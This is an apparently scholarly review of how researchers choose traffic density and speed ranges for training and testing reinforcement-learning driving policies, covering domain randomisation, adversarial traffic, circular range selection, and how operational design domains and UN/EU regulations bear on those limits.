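| Plain | 98.5 / 76.4 / 91.6 | 100 / 99.7 / 100 |
| High-fidelity | 95.2 / 97.5 / 98.2 | 98.9 / 99.6 / 99.9 |
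| Randomised | 56.0 / 66.7 / 99.3 | 80.4 / 89.0 / 99.4 |

When tested in high-fidelity traffic, the policies trained in randomised traffic did at least as well as those trained in high-fidelity traffic, although their lead of less than one percentage point could be due to chance. Training in high-fidelity traffic also took more than three times as long. Lin and colleagues conclude that high-fidelity traffic is better suited to testing than to training.

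In merging, the policy trained with randomisation had a success rate of 91.6% in plain traffic, about seven points lower than the policy trained in plain traffic. This is surprising, because the default drivers are in the middle of the training range. One possible reason is that a mixture of drivers regularly leaves large gaps, so a policy can learn to wait for one, whereas identical drivers may leave few.

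### The tests in denser traffic

Lin and colleagues then raised the inflow of the high-fidelity traffic without retraining the policies.

| Task | Vehicles per second | Success, plain training | Success, randomised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.14 (as in training) | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| Motorway | 0.18 | 93.9% | 99.8% |
| Motorway | 0.20 | 66.5% | 99.9% |
| Merging | 0.56 (as in training) | 95.9% | 98.2% |
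| Merging | 0.72 | 93.3% | 98.5% |
| Merging | 0.89 | 91.9% | 98.2% |

The motorway result is striking because the policy from randomised traffic had never trained at a higher inflow. Slow driving doesn't explain it either, since at 0.20 vehicles per second this policy averaged 15.2 m/s, compared with 15.8 m/s for the other policy.

The density of this traffic is less certain, because Lin and colleagues' stated densities don't match their inflows. The density per lane rose from about 17 to 24 vehicles per kilometre if the surrounding cars drove at the default 8.33 m/s, or from 11 to about 16 if the stated density is right. Both ranges are far below the critical density of about 65 for these driver settings, so the test covers a 43% increase in density within light traffic, but no congestion.

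A modest increase in density could still matter a lot for this task because it leaves the policy less room. The average gap shrinks from about 55 m to 37 m, and the reward penalises the policy whenever it is less than 25 m behind the car ahead, so the spare distance falls from about 30 m to 12 m. At the speeds above, the ego vehicle drives almost twice as fast as the others and passes about 8 cars per lane in the lighter traffic and 11 in the denser. That increase is too small to be the main reason failures rose thirtyfold.

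Training with varied drivers may have prepared the policy for short gaps. Over the length of the road, a car whose maximum speed is one standard deviation above the mean (8.67 m/s) gains about 80 m on a car one standard deviation below it (8.00 m/s), which is more than the average spacing of 60 m. Cars therefore bunch up behind slow drivers, and the policy encounters high local densities even though the inflow stays constant. In plain traffic, all cars have the same maximum speed and mostly keep the gaps they entered with. Lin and colleagues didn't measure local density, but recording the gaps around the ego vehicle during training would test this explanation.

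The merging results are weaker evidence about density. If the main road has one lane, its capacity with the default drivers is about 0.54 vehicles per second, slightly less than the training inflow. In that case, inflows of 0.72 and 0.89 may have lengthened the queue at the entrance while adding hardly any traffic at the merging point. The high-fidelity cars follow different rules near the ego vehicle, so the road's capacity could be higher with them.

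Neither task compares the designer's two options. A comparison would require another policy, trained among default drivers with inflow varying from 0.14 to 0.20. If that policy also reached 99.9%, varying the density directly would be just as good for this purpose.

### The effect of each driver setting

Lin and colleagues also trained policies with all but one of the settings randomised. The table gives these policies' success rates in randomised and in high-fidelity traffic.

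| Setting left constant | Merging | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% / 98.2% | 99.4% / 99.9% |
| Acceleration exponent | 99.9% / 95.6% | 97.2% / 99.9% |
| Time gap | 92.5% / 94.1% | 98.5% / 99.6% |
| Maximum acceleration | 97.3% / 97.7% | 98.3% / 99.9% |
| Maximum deceleration | 94.2% / 96.8% | 99.4% / 100% |
| Maximum speed | 65.0% / 93.7% | 89.9% / 99.5% |
| Eagerness to change lane | not tested | 100% / 100% |
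| Assertiveness | not tested | 97.7% / 99.9% |
| All | 56.0% / 95.2% | 80.4% / 98.9% |

In randomised merging traffic, leaving the maximum speed constant during training was almost as bad as randomising nothing. The timing of a merge makes this plausible. A car at the default speed takes 12 s to cover the 100 m before the merging point. In that time, a car 1 m/s slower falls 12 m behind where it would have been in training, and the average spacing on the main road is only about 15 m. The policy receives the other cars' speeds, but if those speeds hardly vary in training, it gains little from learning to use them.

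The test exaggerates the importance of speed, though, because the test traffic contains the variation that this policy was trained without. In high-fidelity traffic the loss was 4.5 percentage points, about the same as the 4.1 points for the time gap. The maximum speeds also span only 26 to 34 km/h, so we can't tell from the experiment which settings would matter most at real motorway speeds. Lin and colleagues also didn't train a policy with only the maximum speed randomised, which would show whether the other settings need to be randomised too.

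Randomising more parameters can make a policy perform worse. In *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025), policies trained with only tyre friction randomised had shorter lap times than policies trained with all the vehicle's parameters randomised. Removing one setting at a time in simulation can also lead to the wrong choice of what to randomise. *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025) reports a success rate in simulation of 75% with full randomisation and 80% without random disturbances, but only the policy trained with full randomisation worked on the real car.

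Designers also have to decide whether to draw the settings once per episode or separately for each vehicle. *Sim2Signal* (2026), a benchmark for traffic lights, redraws the time gap, minimum gap, acceleration, deceleration and vehicle length for each episode. If all vehicles share those values, traffic is cautious in some episodes and aggressive in others, so average density and speed vary too. When each vehicle gets its own values, as in Lin and colleagues' method, most of that variation between episodes averages out.

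### What the policy can know about the traffic

Varied traffic helps most when the policy can tell which kind it is in. Reinforcement learning often estimates $Q(s,a)$, the expected future return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. As *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) explains, training over randomised parameters $\phi$ produces an average,

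$$\mu(s,a)\approx\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[Q(s,a;\phi)\big].$$

Suppose a lane change gains 1 point if the driver behind reacts quickly and loses 20 if that driver reacts slowly, while waiting is worth 0. If 10% of drivers are slow, the average value of changing lane is $0.9-2=-1.1$, so the policy always waits, even though 90% of gaps are safe. If 2% are slow, the average is $+0.58$, so the policy always changes lane and collides in 2% of cases. A policy that could recognise slow drivers would avoid both problems. For this reason, *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* treats a policy without the context as a lower bound on performance, and one that receives the true context as an upper bound.

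Lin and colleagues' policies receive the current positions and speeds of nearby cars, but no speed limit and no record of earlier steps. They can still infer some of the context. In free flow, a car's speed indicates its driver's maximum speed. When a car follows another steadily, the gap indicates $T$. At 8.33 m/s, the gap is about 6 m with $T$ = 0.5 s and 14.5 m with $T$ = 1.5 s. But the policies can't observe how hard a driver will brake until the driver does so, so they can only allow for the possibility of hard braking.

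Density is also hard to judge from a single moment. *Behavioral Heterogeneity as Quantum-Inspired Representation* measures it by counting the road users in a region around the vehicle. A 100 m stretch of Lin and colleagues' two-lane road would contain 3.4 cars on average in the lighter traffic and 4.8 in the denser. If cars arrive at random, the count typically varies by about two, so one count hardly distinguishes the two densities. A policy with memory could average over many more cars.

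A designer can safely give the policy any context that the vehicle will also know after deployment, such as the speed limit or its own condition. In *SHRED* (2026), the simulator scales each vehicle's response to throttle and steering by random factors from 0.5 to 1.5 and includes those factors in the policy's observations. But sensors can't measure another driver's temperament, so the vehicle has to infer it, as *Improving Automated Driving through POMDP Planning with Human Internal States* (2020) notes. *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025) describes a common solution, which is to train a policy on the true hidden parameters and replace them after deployment with estimates from recent observations. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a neural network that reads a sequence of recent steps and summarises properties such as density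 and other drivers' aggressiveness. It learns this summary by using it to predict how the traffic will move next. Such an estimator also has a training range, so its estimates may be wrong in unfamiliar traffic, where the policy most depends on them.

Driver settings are easier to infer when they are correlated. If fast drivers also tend to follow closely, a car's speed is a clue to the time gap it will keep, even before it catches up with another car. In a simulated freeway study, *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants* (2017) found that estimating driver settings during the drive could greatly improve performance when the settings were correlated. *Sim2Signal* draws each setting independently, and Lin and colleagues specify no correlations either. Independent draws cover more combinations, but a policy trained on them can't learn to infer one setting from another.

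### Whether realistic traffic trains better policies

Designers can also copy driver behaviour from recordings. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, tested whether more realistic simulated drivers train better policies. They used recordings from German motorways to fit three formulas, including the Intelligent Driver Model, and to train three neural networks to imitate the recorded drivers. Two further models accelerate and steer at random. The formulas almost never crashed in simulation, whereas the networks crashed in 45 to 63% of cases and the random drivers in over 90%.

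Jiang and colleagues trained a policy with each model on a three-lane road with 20 vehicles, using three random seeds, and tested every policy against all eight kinds of driver. They refitted the models to separate recordings for these tests. The policy trained among Intelligent Driver Model drivers earned an average reward of 26.9 when tested among the same kind of driver. Policies trained with the other two formulas or with any of the three networks earned more in that test.

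They also checked whether standard measures of realism could pick the best training traffic. If $R$ is a policy's average reward over all eight tests, the regret of a measure is

$$\frac{R_{\max}-R_{\text{chosen}}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}},$$

which is 0 if the measure picks the best training model and 1 if it picks the worst. One widely used measure, the Fréchet distance, had a regret anywhere from 0 to 0.85, depending on how Jiang and colleagues condensed the trajectories into a few numbers.

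Comparing speeds, accelerations, headways and relative speeds gave a regret of 0.00 on the motorway. The network selected this way crashed in 63% of cases, so "realistic" here means only that the four distributions match. The comparison also ranked both kinds of random driver above all three formulas, even though the random drivers trained poor policies, so its success on the motorway seems to have been luck. In the second task, in which a robot takes an object from a person, its regret was 1.00.

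Jiang and colleagues suggest that training with difficult drivers helps as long as the drivers' behaviour retains some structure. Their average across the eight test models is biased towards this conclusion, because five of the models crash often, which gives an advantage to policies that are used to erratic traffic. The result among Intelligent Driver Model drivers doesn't have this bias. The experiment never varied the number of vehicles, so it doesn't show whether training with difficult drivers also prepares a policy for denser traffic.

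Two studies are relevant to why realism scores and training value can differ. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) found that existing learned simulators are biased towards scenes in which they control every vehicle, but during training the ego vehicle follows its own policy. *SimScale* (2025) compared training data in which the surrounding traffic reacts to the ego vehicle with data in which it doesn't. Reactive traffic raised the driving score from 43.7 to 44.4 with one image-processing network and from 45.6 to 46.7 with another, even though the reactive data contained fewer scenes.

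### Traffic that works against the policy

Difficult traffic can also be deliberate. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Transfer Learning of Driving Policy via Socially Adversarial Traffic Flow*, looked for drivers who would challenge a policy without simply ramming it. They gave each driver $i$ an angle $c_i$ between 0° and 90°, which determines how much that driver cares about others:

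$$R_i^{c}=\cos c_i\,R_i+\sin c_i\,\bar R_{-i}.$$

$R_i$ is the driver's own reward and $\bar R_{-i}$ is the average reward of everyone else. If cutting in raises a driver's own reward by 1 and lowers the others' average by 2, it is worth 1 to a driver at 0° and −0.7 to one at 45°, and drivers above about 27° don't cut in.

First, all the vehicles learned to drive together, each knowing the others' angles. Zhang and colleagues then held this driving behaviour fixed and trained an adversary that can only give the surrounding cars a false angle for the ego vehicle. The cars may then slow down in front of the ego vehicle or occupy the lane it wants, but they still drive in ways they learned while cooperating. The ego vehicle's policy and the adversary took turns learning.

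This adversary lowered the success rates of policies trained in ordinary simulated traffic by 1 to 6 percentage points. FailMaker, an earlier method that Zhang and colleagues adapted for comparison, trains the surrounding drivers to make the ego vehicle fail, and lowered success rates by 21 to 89 points. In traffic not used in their training, policies trained against the weaker adversary had the highest success rates at an intersection, a bottleneck, a merge and a roundabout, while those trained against FailMaker did worst overall.

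Unlike Jiang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found that the best policy in each kind of traffic was always the one trained in it. Jiang and colleagues trained for only 40,000 steps, and difficult traffic may help most early in training because it produces more collisions to learn from. Neither group tested this.

The strength of an adversary also depends on traffic density. In Zhang and colleagues' version of FailMaker, about half of the drivers are hostile, so the chance that an ego vehicle meets no hostile driver falls from about one in two with one neighbour to about one in sixteen with four. Raising the density without reducing the share of hostile drivers therefore also strengthens the attack, and may produce traffic in which the policy can hardly ever succeed.

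## The reasons researchers give for the limits of their ranges

A designer who varies density or speed has to choose a lowest and a highest value. Researchers justify these limits by the simulator's default, the values in an earlier paper, the traffic in which the problem being studied occurs, a target speed, preliminary runs or computing time, and some give no reason. Most of these reasons are adequate for comparing methods or studying one effect, but they give little information about the traffic a vehicle will meet on a particular road. For that, a designer needs regulations and road data.

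### The simulator's default

Zwetsloot's default of 7 vehicles per lane comes from a faster variant of the highway-env motorway, which has 20 vehicles on three lanes and episodes of 20 steps instead of 40. Zwetsloot used this variant to speed up training, then built ranges such as 6 to 9 vehicles around its default. The limits of those ranges therefore probably reflect computing speed more than conditions on any real motorway.

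Other researchers can reproduce default settings exactly, and a designer who keeps them can't have picked them to make a new method look better. But default traffic isn't necessarily typical of real traffic. In Lin and colleagues' motorway task, for example, the surrounding cars have a default maximum speed of 30 km/h, far below normal motorway speeds.

Lin and colleagues centred most of their intervals on the defaults and gave no reason for the widths. They justified drawing the values from a bell curve by citing an earlier study that found five of the driver settings to be roughly normally distributed, but they also used a bell curve for the two lane-changing settings, which that finding doesn't cover. The way they used the finding can't justify the widths either, because they chose each interval first and then set the standard deviation to a sixth of it. They could have set the limits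 directly from the means and standard deviations measured in real traffic.

A setting left at its default can also matter more than the parameter being tested. Ahmad and colleagues found that success rates hardly changed with the number of vehicles, but that narrower lanes lowered them at the intersection. The default intersection has two lanes in each direction, and the policies had learned to change lane from both. With less room, vehicles changing from the inside lane sometimes got stuck until time ran out, or hit the road's edge.

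### Values from earlier papers

*LORD* (2024), which uses large AI models to design the reward, took its highway-env set-up from the code of an earlier method, GRAD. All the policies it compares were trained on four lanes with a density setting of 2, then tested in the same conditions and on five lanes with settings of 2.5 and 3. Using the same training traffic for every method makes the comparison fair, but it isn't a reason to choose a density of 2. The denser tests also add a lane, so they don't isolate the effect of density.

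The test episodes were also half as long as the training episodes. If the risk of a crash is constant over time, a policy that completes 81% of the long episodes completes 90% of the short ones. Comparing success rates across papers with the same density setting therefore also requires checking the episode length.

The same inflow can also produce different traffic on another road. *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion* (2021) used the inflows from a small merge in a single-lane model of a merge on Interstate 696 in the United States, with 3.1 km of road before the merging point and 5.1 km after it. Automated vehicles made up 10% of the main inflow. The central controller controlled at most 5 automated vehicles on the small road and 30 on the large one, which suggests that the large road held about six times as many vehicles. Keeping the inflow constant is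 a good way to study the effect of road length, but it doesn't show that Interstate 696 carries that inflow.

Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, cite earlier literature for their key settings in general. They trained a policy called CARRL to turn left across oncoming traffic in SUMO. During training, an adversary could falsify the policy's observations in at most 5 of an episode's 30 steps, so the adversary had to learn which moments were critical. Vehicles could drive at up to 15 m/s, and a new one arrived each second with a probability of 0.5. The tests used probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 as well as 0.5. These values suggest that Fan and colleagues' earlier study, which gave 0.5 for training but 0.03 and 0.07 for the tests, may have misprinted 0.3 and 0.7.

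The three probabilities correspond to 1,080, 1,800 and 2,520 vehicles per hour, which would be 20, 33 and 47 vehicles per kilometre in a single lane at 15 m/s. An Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) lane with a desired speed of 15 m/s and otherwise typical settings can carry only about 0.54 vehicles per second. If all the arrivals used one lane, raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.7 would therefore increase the actual flow by at most about 9%, and the remaining vehicles would wait to enter. With two lanes, the whole 40% increase could reach the intersection. There may well be several lanes, since the policy observes vehicles in neighbouring ones, but the flow would have to be measured to know how much it actually increased.

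CARRL's results changed little in the denser traffic. At the training density, its success rate was 96% under a weak attack and 61% under the strongest. With an arrival probability of 0.7, Wei and colleagues report a rate approaching 100% under the weak attack and above 50% under the strongest. They report no tests at 0.3 or 0.7 without an attack. Without attacks at the training density, CARRL averaged 11.0 m/s, compared with 13.0 m/s for a policy trained with the standard algorithm PPO. The lower speed shortens CARRL's stopping distance by 28%, which may explain some of its robustness.

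Earlier literature is a weak reason for the traffic limits, because Wei and colleagues cite it for a list of settings, from the learning rate to the number of attack steps. They also say they tuned the key settings carefully to give the competing methods a fair chance. That is sensible for a learning rate, but if they tuned the traffic range this way, it would depend on the results. They don't say whether they did.

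### The traffic in which the problem occurs

In *Learning a Robust Multiagent Driving Policy for Traffic Congestion Reduction* (2021), Zhang, Macke and colleagues trained automated vehicles to reduce congestion where a side road joins a motorway. They studied main-road inflows of 1,600 to 2,000 vehicles per hour, plus 200 from the side road, because simulated human traffic tends to congest at these values. They trained separate policies at main-road inflows of 1,650, 1,850 and 2,000, which produce low, medium and high congestion.

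This is a good reason for a study of congestion. At 800 vehicles per hour there may be no wave for a policy to learn to remove. Limiting the range also allows a definite claim that the policy improves on human drivers in traffic where they cause jams. But the researchers chose the range because human drivers perform badly there, so the improvement within it will usually be larger than the average over a whole day. In lighter traffic the policy can improve little, and it could still do harm, for instance by leaving unnecessarily large gaps.

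The limits also depend on the simulated drivers, because a queue forms at a lower inflow when drivers keep a longer time gap. A designer who sets limits for this reason should therefore find the congested range again whenever the driver model changes.

### A target speed

Kreidieh, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Generalizable Multi-Lane Mixed-Autonomy Behaviors in Single Lane Representations of Traffic*, trained policies to smooth stop-and-go waves on single-lane rings with one to four automated vehicles. They drew a new ring length for each run, between 250 and 360 m per automated vehicle, so that the policy wouldn't fit only one speed. They chose these limits so that perfectly even traffic would move at 5 to 10 m/s.

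The IDM makes it possible to check the limits. In even traffic nobody accelerates and no gap is closing, so

$$0=1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s_0+vT}{s}\right)^2,$$

and solving for the gap gives

$$s_e(v)=\frac{s_0+vT}{\sqrt{1-(v/v_0)^4}}.$$

Kreidieh and colleagues use $v_0$ = 30 m/s, $T$ = 1 s and $s_0$ = 2 m. The equilibrium gap is then 7.00 m at 5 m/s and 12.07 m at 10 m/s. A ring with $N$ vehicles of length $l$ must have the length

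$$L=N\,\big(s_e(v)+l\big).$$

They don't state $N$ or $l$. The table therefore tries two vehicle counts with 5 m vehicles, and adds a longer time gap.

| Speed of even traffic | 21 vehicles, $T$ = 1 s | 22 vehicles, $T$ = 1 s | 21 vehicles, $T$ = 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 252 m | 264 m | 305 m |
| 10 m/s | 359 m | 376 m | 464 m |

With 21 vehicles, the calculation gives the published limits almost exactly. One automated vehicle in 21 is also 4.8% of the traffic, close to the 5% that Kreidieh and colleagues used in their later tests. But 22 vehicles of 4.3 m would fit equally well, so the count remains a guess. With 22 vehicles of 5 m, the published lengths would correspond to speeds of 4.4 to 9.3 m/s, still close to the target.

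The driver settings matter more. If drivers kept a time gap of 1.5 s, rings of 250 to 360 m with 21 vehicles would have even speeds of only 3.3 to 6.8 m/s. Limits derived from a target speed are therefore only as reliable as the driver model. Kreidieh and colleagues took their settings from earlier work on the section of Interstate 210 in Los Angeles that they wanted to imitate, which makes their conversion from speed to length more credible.

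A target speed makes the limits reproducible, but researchers still need a reason for choosing that speed. In a figure caption, Kreidieh and colleagues add that the ring lengths approximately match the densities they expected on Interstate 210. With 21 vehicles on the ring, these lengths give densities of 58 to 84 vehicles per kilometre. The same range of lengths can match both the speeds and the densities if drivers on the ring behave like those on the motorway.

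The target range also leaves out some traffic in which waves form. Write $f$ for the acceleration in the IDM, and $f_s$, $f_v$ and $f_{\Delta v}$ for how fast it changes with the gap, the speed and the closing speed. In a long line of identical cars, small disturbances grow when

$$\tfrac12 f_v^2+f_v f_{\Delta v}<f_s.$$

With the study's settings, which include a maximum acceleration of 1.3 m/s² and comfortable braking at 2 m/s², the left side is 0.17 at 10 m/s and the right side is 0.21, so disturbances grow. The two sides become equal only near 18 m/s, at about 38 vehicles per kilometre. Waves can therefore form in evenly spaced traffic at 10 to 18 m/s, but the ring lengths exclude these speeds. A range chosen to cover the conditions in which waves form would have been wider.

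The speeds during training also vary more than the target of 5 to 10 m/s, which describes traffic after the policy has learned to smooth the waves. Until then, vehicles stop and speed up again, so training includes speeds well below 5 m/s. The target speeds also appear in the reward, which penalises an automated vehicle for deviating from the even speed of its ring.

Matching the motorway's speeds and densities in training was not enough for the policies to work there. Kreidieh and colleagues tested them, without retraining, on a simulated mile of Interstate 210. Policies trained on rings without lane changes did poorly and often caused stop-and-go driving. Policies trained with vehicles inserted and removed at random, to imitate lane changes, removed most of the stop-and-go waves. When training included four times as many lane changes as the motorway, the policies learned to leave unnecessarily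 large gaps, which lowered the average speed.

### Preliminary runs and computing time

Zwetsloot used initial tests to choose the values for all the ranges. A one-lane road proved "unsolvable", at least with the training configuration used, so Zwetsloot excluded it and set the training range to 2 to 3 lanes and the test range to 2 to 6.

It isn't clear why the policies failed. On a one-lane road the ego vehicle can't overtake, but it can follow the car ahead, which the IDM does with a short formula. The available actions may be one obstacle. In *LORD*'s configuration of the same simulator, the ego vehicle aims for one of five speeds between 20 and 40 m/s. If the car ahead is 20 m away and drives at 18 m/s, an ego vehicle at its minimum speed of 20 m/s hits it after ten seconds, whatever it has learned. The reward may also have favoured speed too strongly, or the training may have been too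 short.

Testing a hand-written rule with the same observations and actions could distinguish these cases. If the rule follows the car ahead safely, the condition is solvable and the learned policy has failed at it. If no sequence of actions avoids a collision, excluding the condition is reasonable, but the simulation's controls are the cause, not one-lane roads. Either way, the experiment provides no evidence that the policy can drive on a one-lane road.

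Computing time more often limits how many values researchers train on than which values they choose. Because there are countless possible combinations of conditions, Zhang, Macke and colleagues used only three inflows, two ways of placing the automated vehicles and five shares of automated vehicles. Training the resulting 30 policies at about seven hours each took about 210 hours, and ten inflows would have raised that to about 700. Computing time explains why they used only three inflows, but they chose those particular three because of congestion.

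### Limits without a stated reason

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, trained policies on simulated motorways in CARLA. A safe-distance rule checks each action that the main network proposes. If the action is unsafe, the vehicle uses other networks that cannot choose it. They trained at Level C, which they describe as medium density, and tested at six levels, A to F. They give no reason for the limits of the six levels or for the speeds.

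The gaps between vehicles were 20 to 30 m at Level A, 10 to 20 m at Level C and 5 to 10 m at Level F. With 5 m vehicles, these gaps give densities of about 33, 50 and 80 vehicles per kilometre of lane. The surrounding vehicles started at 5 to 6 m/s, and the ego vehicle's limit was 10 m/s, or 36 km/h.

With the typical motorway settings of the IDM, the starting speed fits only the densest level, Level F, where the average gap is 7.5 m and the equilibrium speed is 5.5 m/s. The equilibrium speed would be about 13 m/s at Level C and about 20 m/s at Level A. The lighter levels therefore resemble a road on which everyone drives slowly for a reason other than density, such as a low speed limit. Traffic started slow at every level, although the density levels alone might suggest a range from fast, flowing traffic to a jam.

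In the two-lane task, the complete system finished every test episode without a collision, compared with 8.6% of episodes for a standard deep Q-network, which learns the value of each action. Yan and colleagues also report that the system stayed close to collision-free at all six densities. A distance rule that works the same way at every density plausibly explains this, as in Ahmad and colleagues' study. When neighbouring vehicles sometimes forced their way into the lane, 7% of two-lane episodes and 13% of multi-lane episodes ended in a collision.

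These results don't extend to motorway speeds, because the ego vehicle detects others only up to 50 m away. Braking at 6 m/s², it needs 8 m to stop from 10 m/s but would need 75 m from 30 m/s.

### Ranges and reasons in eight papers

The table lists the limits from eight of these papers. These are only a sample, so the table can't show how common each reason is among driving studies.

| Paper | Parameter | Training | Tests | Stated reason |
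|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Macke and colleagues, 2021 | Main-road inflow per hour | 1,650, 1,850 or 2,000 | 1,600 to 2,000 | Human traffic congests |
| Kreidieh and colleagues, 2022 | Ring length per automated vehicle | 250 to 360 m | Simulated Interstate 210 | Even speed of 5 to 10 m/s; densities on the target road |
| Lin and colleagues, 2024 | Maximum speed of other cars | 7.33 to 9.33 m/s | Same, plus default and high-fidelity traffic | None for the width |
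| *LORD*, 2024 | Density setting | 2 | 2, 2.5, 3 | Code of an earlier method |
| Ahmad and colleagues, 2025 | Vehicles at the intersection | 30 | 20, 30, 40 | Default configuration |
| Zwetsloot, 2025 | Vehicles per lane | 6 to 9, 7 to 9, or 8 to 9 | 5 to 10 | Initial tests |
| Zwetsloot, 2025 | Lanes | 2 to 3 | 2 to 6 | One lane "unsolvable" |
| Wei and colleagues, 2026 | Arrival probability per second | 0.5 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | Earlier literature, for key settings in general |
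| Wei and colleagues, 2026 | Maximum speed | 15 m/s | 15 m/s | Earlier literature, for key settings in general |
| Yan and colleagues, 2026 | Gap between vehicles | 10 to 20 m | 5 to 30 m | None, apart from "medium" density |
| Yan and colleagues, 2026 | Ego vehicle's speed limit | 10 m/s | 10 m/s | None |

Both 2026 papers test several traffic densities but only one speed limit. Wei and colleagues write about autonomous driving in general, although their vehicles can't exceed 54 km/h. The ego vehicle in Yan and colleagues' paper can't exceed 36 km/h, even though they write about highway driving.

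### Limits chosen because the policy works there

Using preliminary runs to choose a range can make the result circular. For example, a designer might test a policy at ten densities, keep those at which it completes at least 95% of episodes, and report that it completes at least 95% throughout its range. This is true by construction, and the same could be reported for any policy that reaches 95% at some of the densities tested.

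Chance makes the reported success rate higher than the true one. With 100 episodes per density, a policy whose true success rate is 93% still reaches a 95% threshold in about 29% of tests. Some densities that should fail will therefore pass, and the designer will report their inflated scores. Running new episodes after choosing the range removes this bias.

Testing on few episodes also makes it hard to find the right limit. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) trained its policy with one vehicle entering the road every two seconds. In tests with one vehicle every eight, four and two seconds, the policy had no collisions in 300 one-minute scenarios. With one vehicle every second, it had 2 collisions in 100. These results give only weak support for setting the upper limit at the training density. If density made no difference, both collisions would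 still fall in the densest group about 6% of the time, and 100 scenarios without a collision at the training density are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%.

Using test results to pick a range can be reasonable. Zwetsloot's study randomised the four properties that seemed to affect performance in early tests. This makes the experiment more sensitive to changes in traffic, so it doesn't make the policy look better than it is. An engineer may also restrict a vehicle to traffic that it handles well, but the paper should then report the restriction as part of the result. If a policy succeeds in 98% of episodes within its range and 40% outside it, and a fifth of the traffic on its road lies outside the range, its overall success rate is 86%.

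When researchers have chosen their limits this way, a reader should look for results in the excluded conditions and for the number of other ranges they tried. The reader should also check whether they fixed the limits before the final tests, and whether they gave competing methods the same chance to choose. If the densities are chosen to suit method A, method B may do worse only because it works best at different ones. If the paper calls a condition impossible, the reader should check whether the researchers tried any controller in it, even a simple hand-written one.

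## Deriving the limits from the roads where the policy will drive

A designer who knows where a vehicle will operate can derive the training range from those roads:

1. State the conditions in which the vehicle is meant to drive.
2. Collect density and speed data from roads that meet those conditions.
3. Set the lowest and highest training values, with a margin beyond the data.
4. Remove combinations of density and speed that cannot occur.
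5. Record the reason for each limit.

### Stating the operational design domain

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is meant to work. The usual definition comes from SAE J3016, the engineering standard that also defines the levels of driving automation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, repeats it almost word for word. The regulation's definition includes restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, as well as "the requisite presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics". An ODD can therefore include limits on traffic, but the definition doesn't say how to express them.

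The taxonomy in ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, sorts driving conditions into scenery, such as the type of road; environmental conditions, such as weather and light; and dynamic elements, which include the surrounding traffic and the vehicle's own speed.

The behaviour of other drivers is harder to include. In *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, suggested that the guidance for new UN rules should name traffic density explicitly and mention traffic behaviour separately, because the ODD does not define behaviour. Congestion begins at a lower density where drivers keep longer time gaps, so two motorways can fit the same ODD description and still need different training ranges.

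The description also has to be specific enough to measure. A designer can't derive limits from "motorways in normal traffic", but can from "the motorway between these two depots, at all hours, at up to 110 km/h", because someone can count the traffic on that road. For example, one use that the EU regulation covers is carrying passengers or goods on a predefined route with fixed start and end points.

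### Why the rules limit speed more often than density

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems. The title of the original proposal, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, limits them to "highways at speeds up to 60 km/h". A session report on GlobalAutoRegs shows that Germany proposed raising the limit to 130 km/h in September 2020. The regulation entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record. In June 2022, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted the 130 km/h amendment, which also added provisions for lane changes.

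The higher speed limit also changed the traffic in which the system was useful. Suppose a motorway has a free-flow speed of 110 km/h, a capacity of 2,200 vehicles per hour per lane and a jam density of 140 vehicles per kilometre. On a triangular fundamental diagram, the curve that relates flow to density, the average speed falls to 60 km/h at about 33 vehicles per kilometre. A car limited to 60 km/h can keep up with the traffic only at that density or above, so the original regulation was in effect for traffic jams. The higher limit added all the free-flowing traffic. A developer who extended the training speeds from 60 to 130 km/h but kept the densities of a jam would have missed much of the change. With braking at 7 m/s², the distance needed to stop also grows from 20 m at 60 km/h to 93 m at 130 km/h.

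A speed limit is easy to apply because a vehicle can measure its own speed, but a density limit is much harder. Under the EU regulation, a system must recognise the boundaries of its ODD and anticipate leaving it. When it reaches a boundary, it must stop the vehicle in the safest possible place, normally without braking harder than 4 m/s². If a manufacturer set a limit of 40 vehicles per kilometre on a motorway, the vehicle would have to estimate the density ahead from the few cars its sensors can detect, which is difficult. Stopping from 110 km/h at 4 m/s² would then take 117 m, and the vehicle might end up stationary on a motorway because traffic was heavy.

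A vehicle therefore probably can't use a busy motorway without being able to drive in congestion. The EU regulation supports this. Its list of conditions that a system must recognise includes rain, fog, light and road category, but not traffic density. Congestion is instead listed among the events to which the vehicle must respond within its ODD. The list of conditions isn't exhaustive and the manufacturer sets the ODD's boundaries, so a density limit is still possible, for instance on a private road whose operator controls how many vehicles enter.

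A rule can also combine a fixed maximum speed with one that depends on the place. For automated parking, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets a maximum of 30 km/h and requires the manufacturer to specify the vehicle's top speed based on the particular ODD, including local speed limits and how narrow the parking area is. The parking system must also avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in its path in the direction of driving. This requirement is far more realistic than it would be on a motorway, because a car travelling at 30 km/h can stop within about 5 m once its brakes act.

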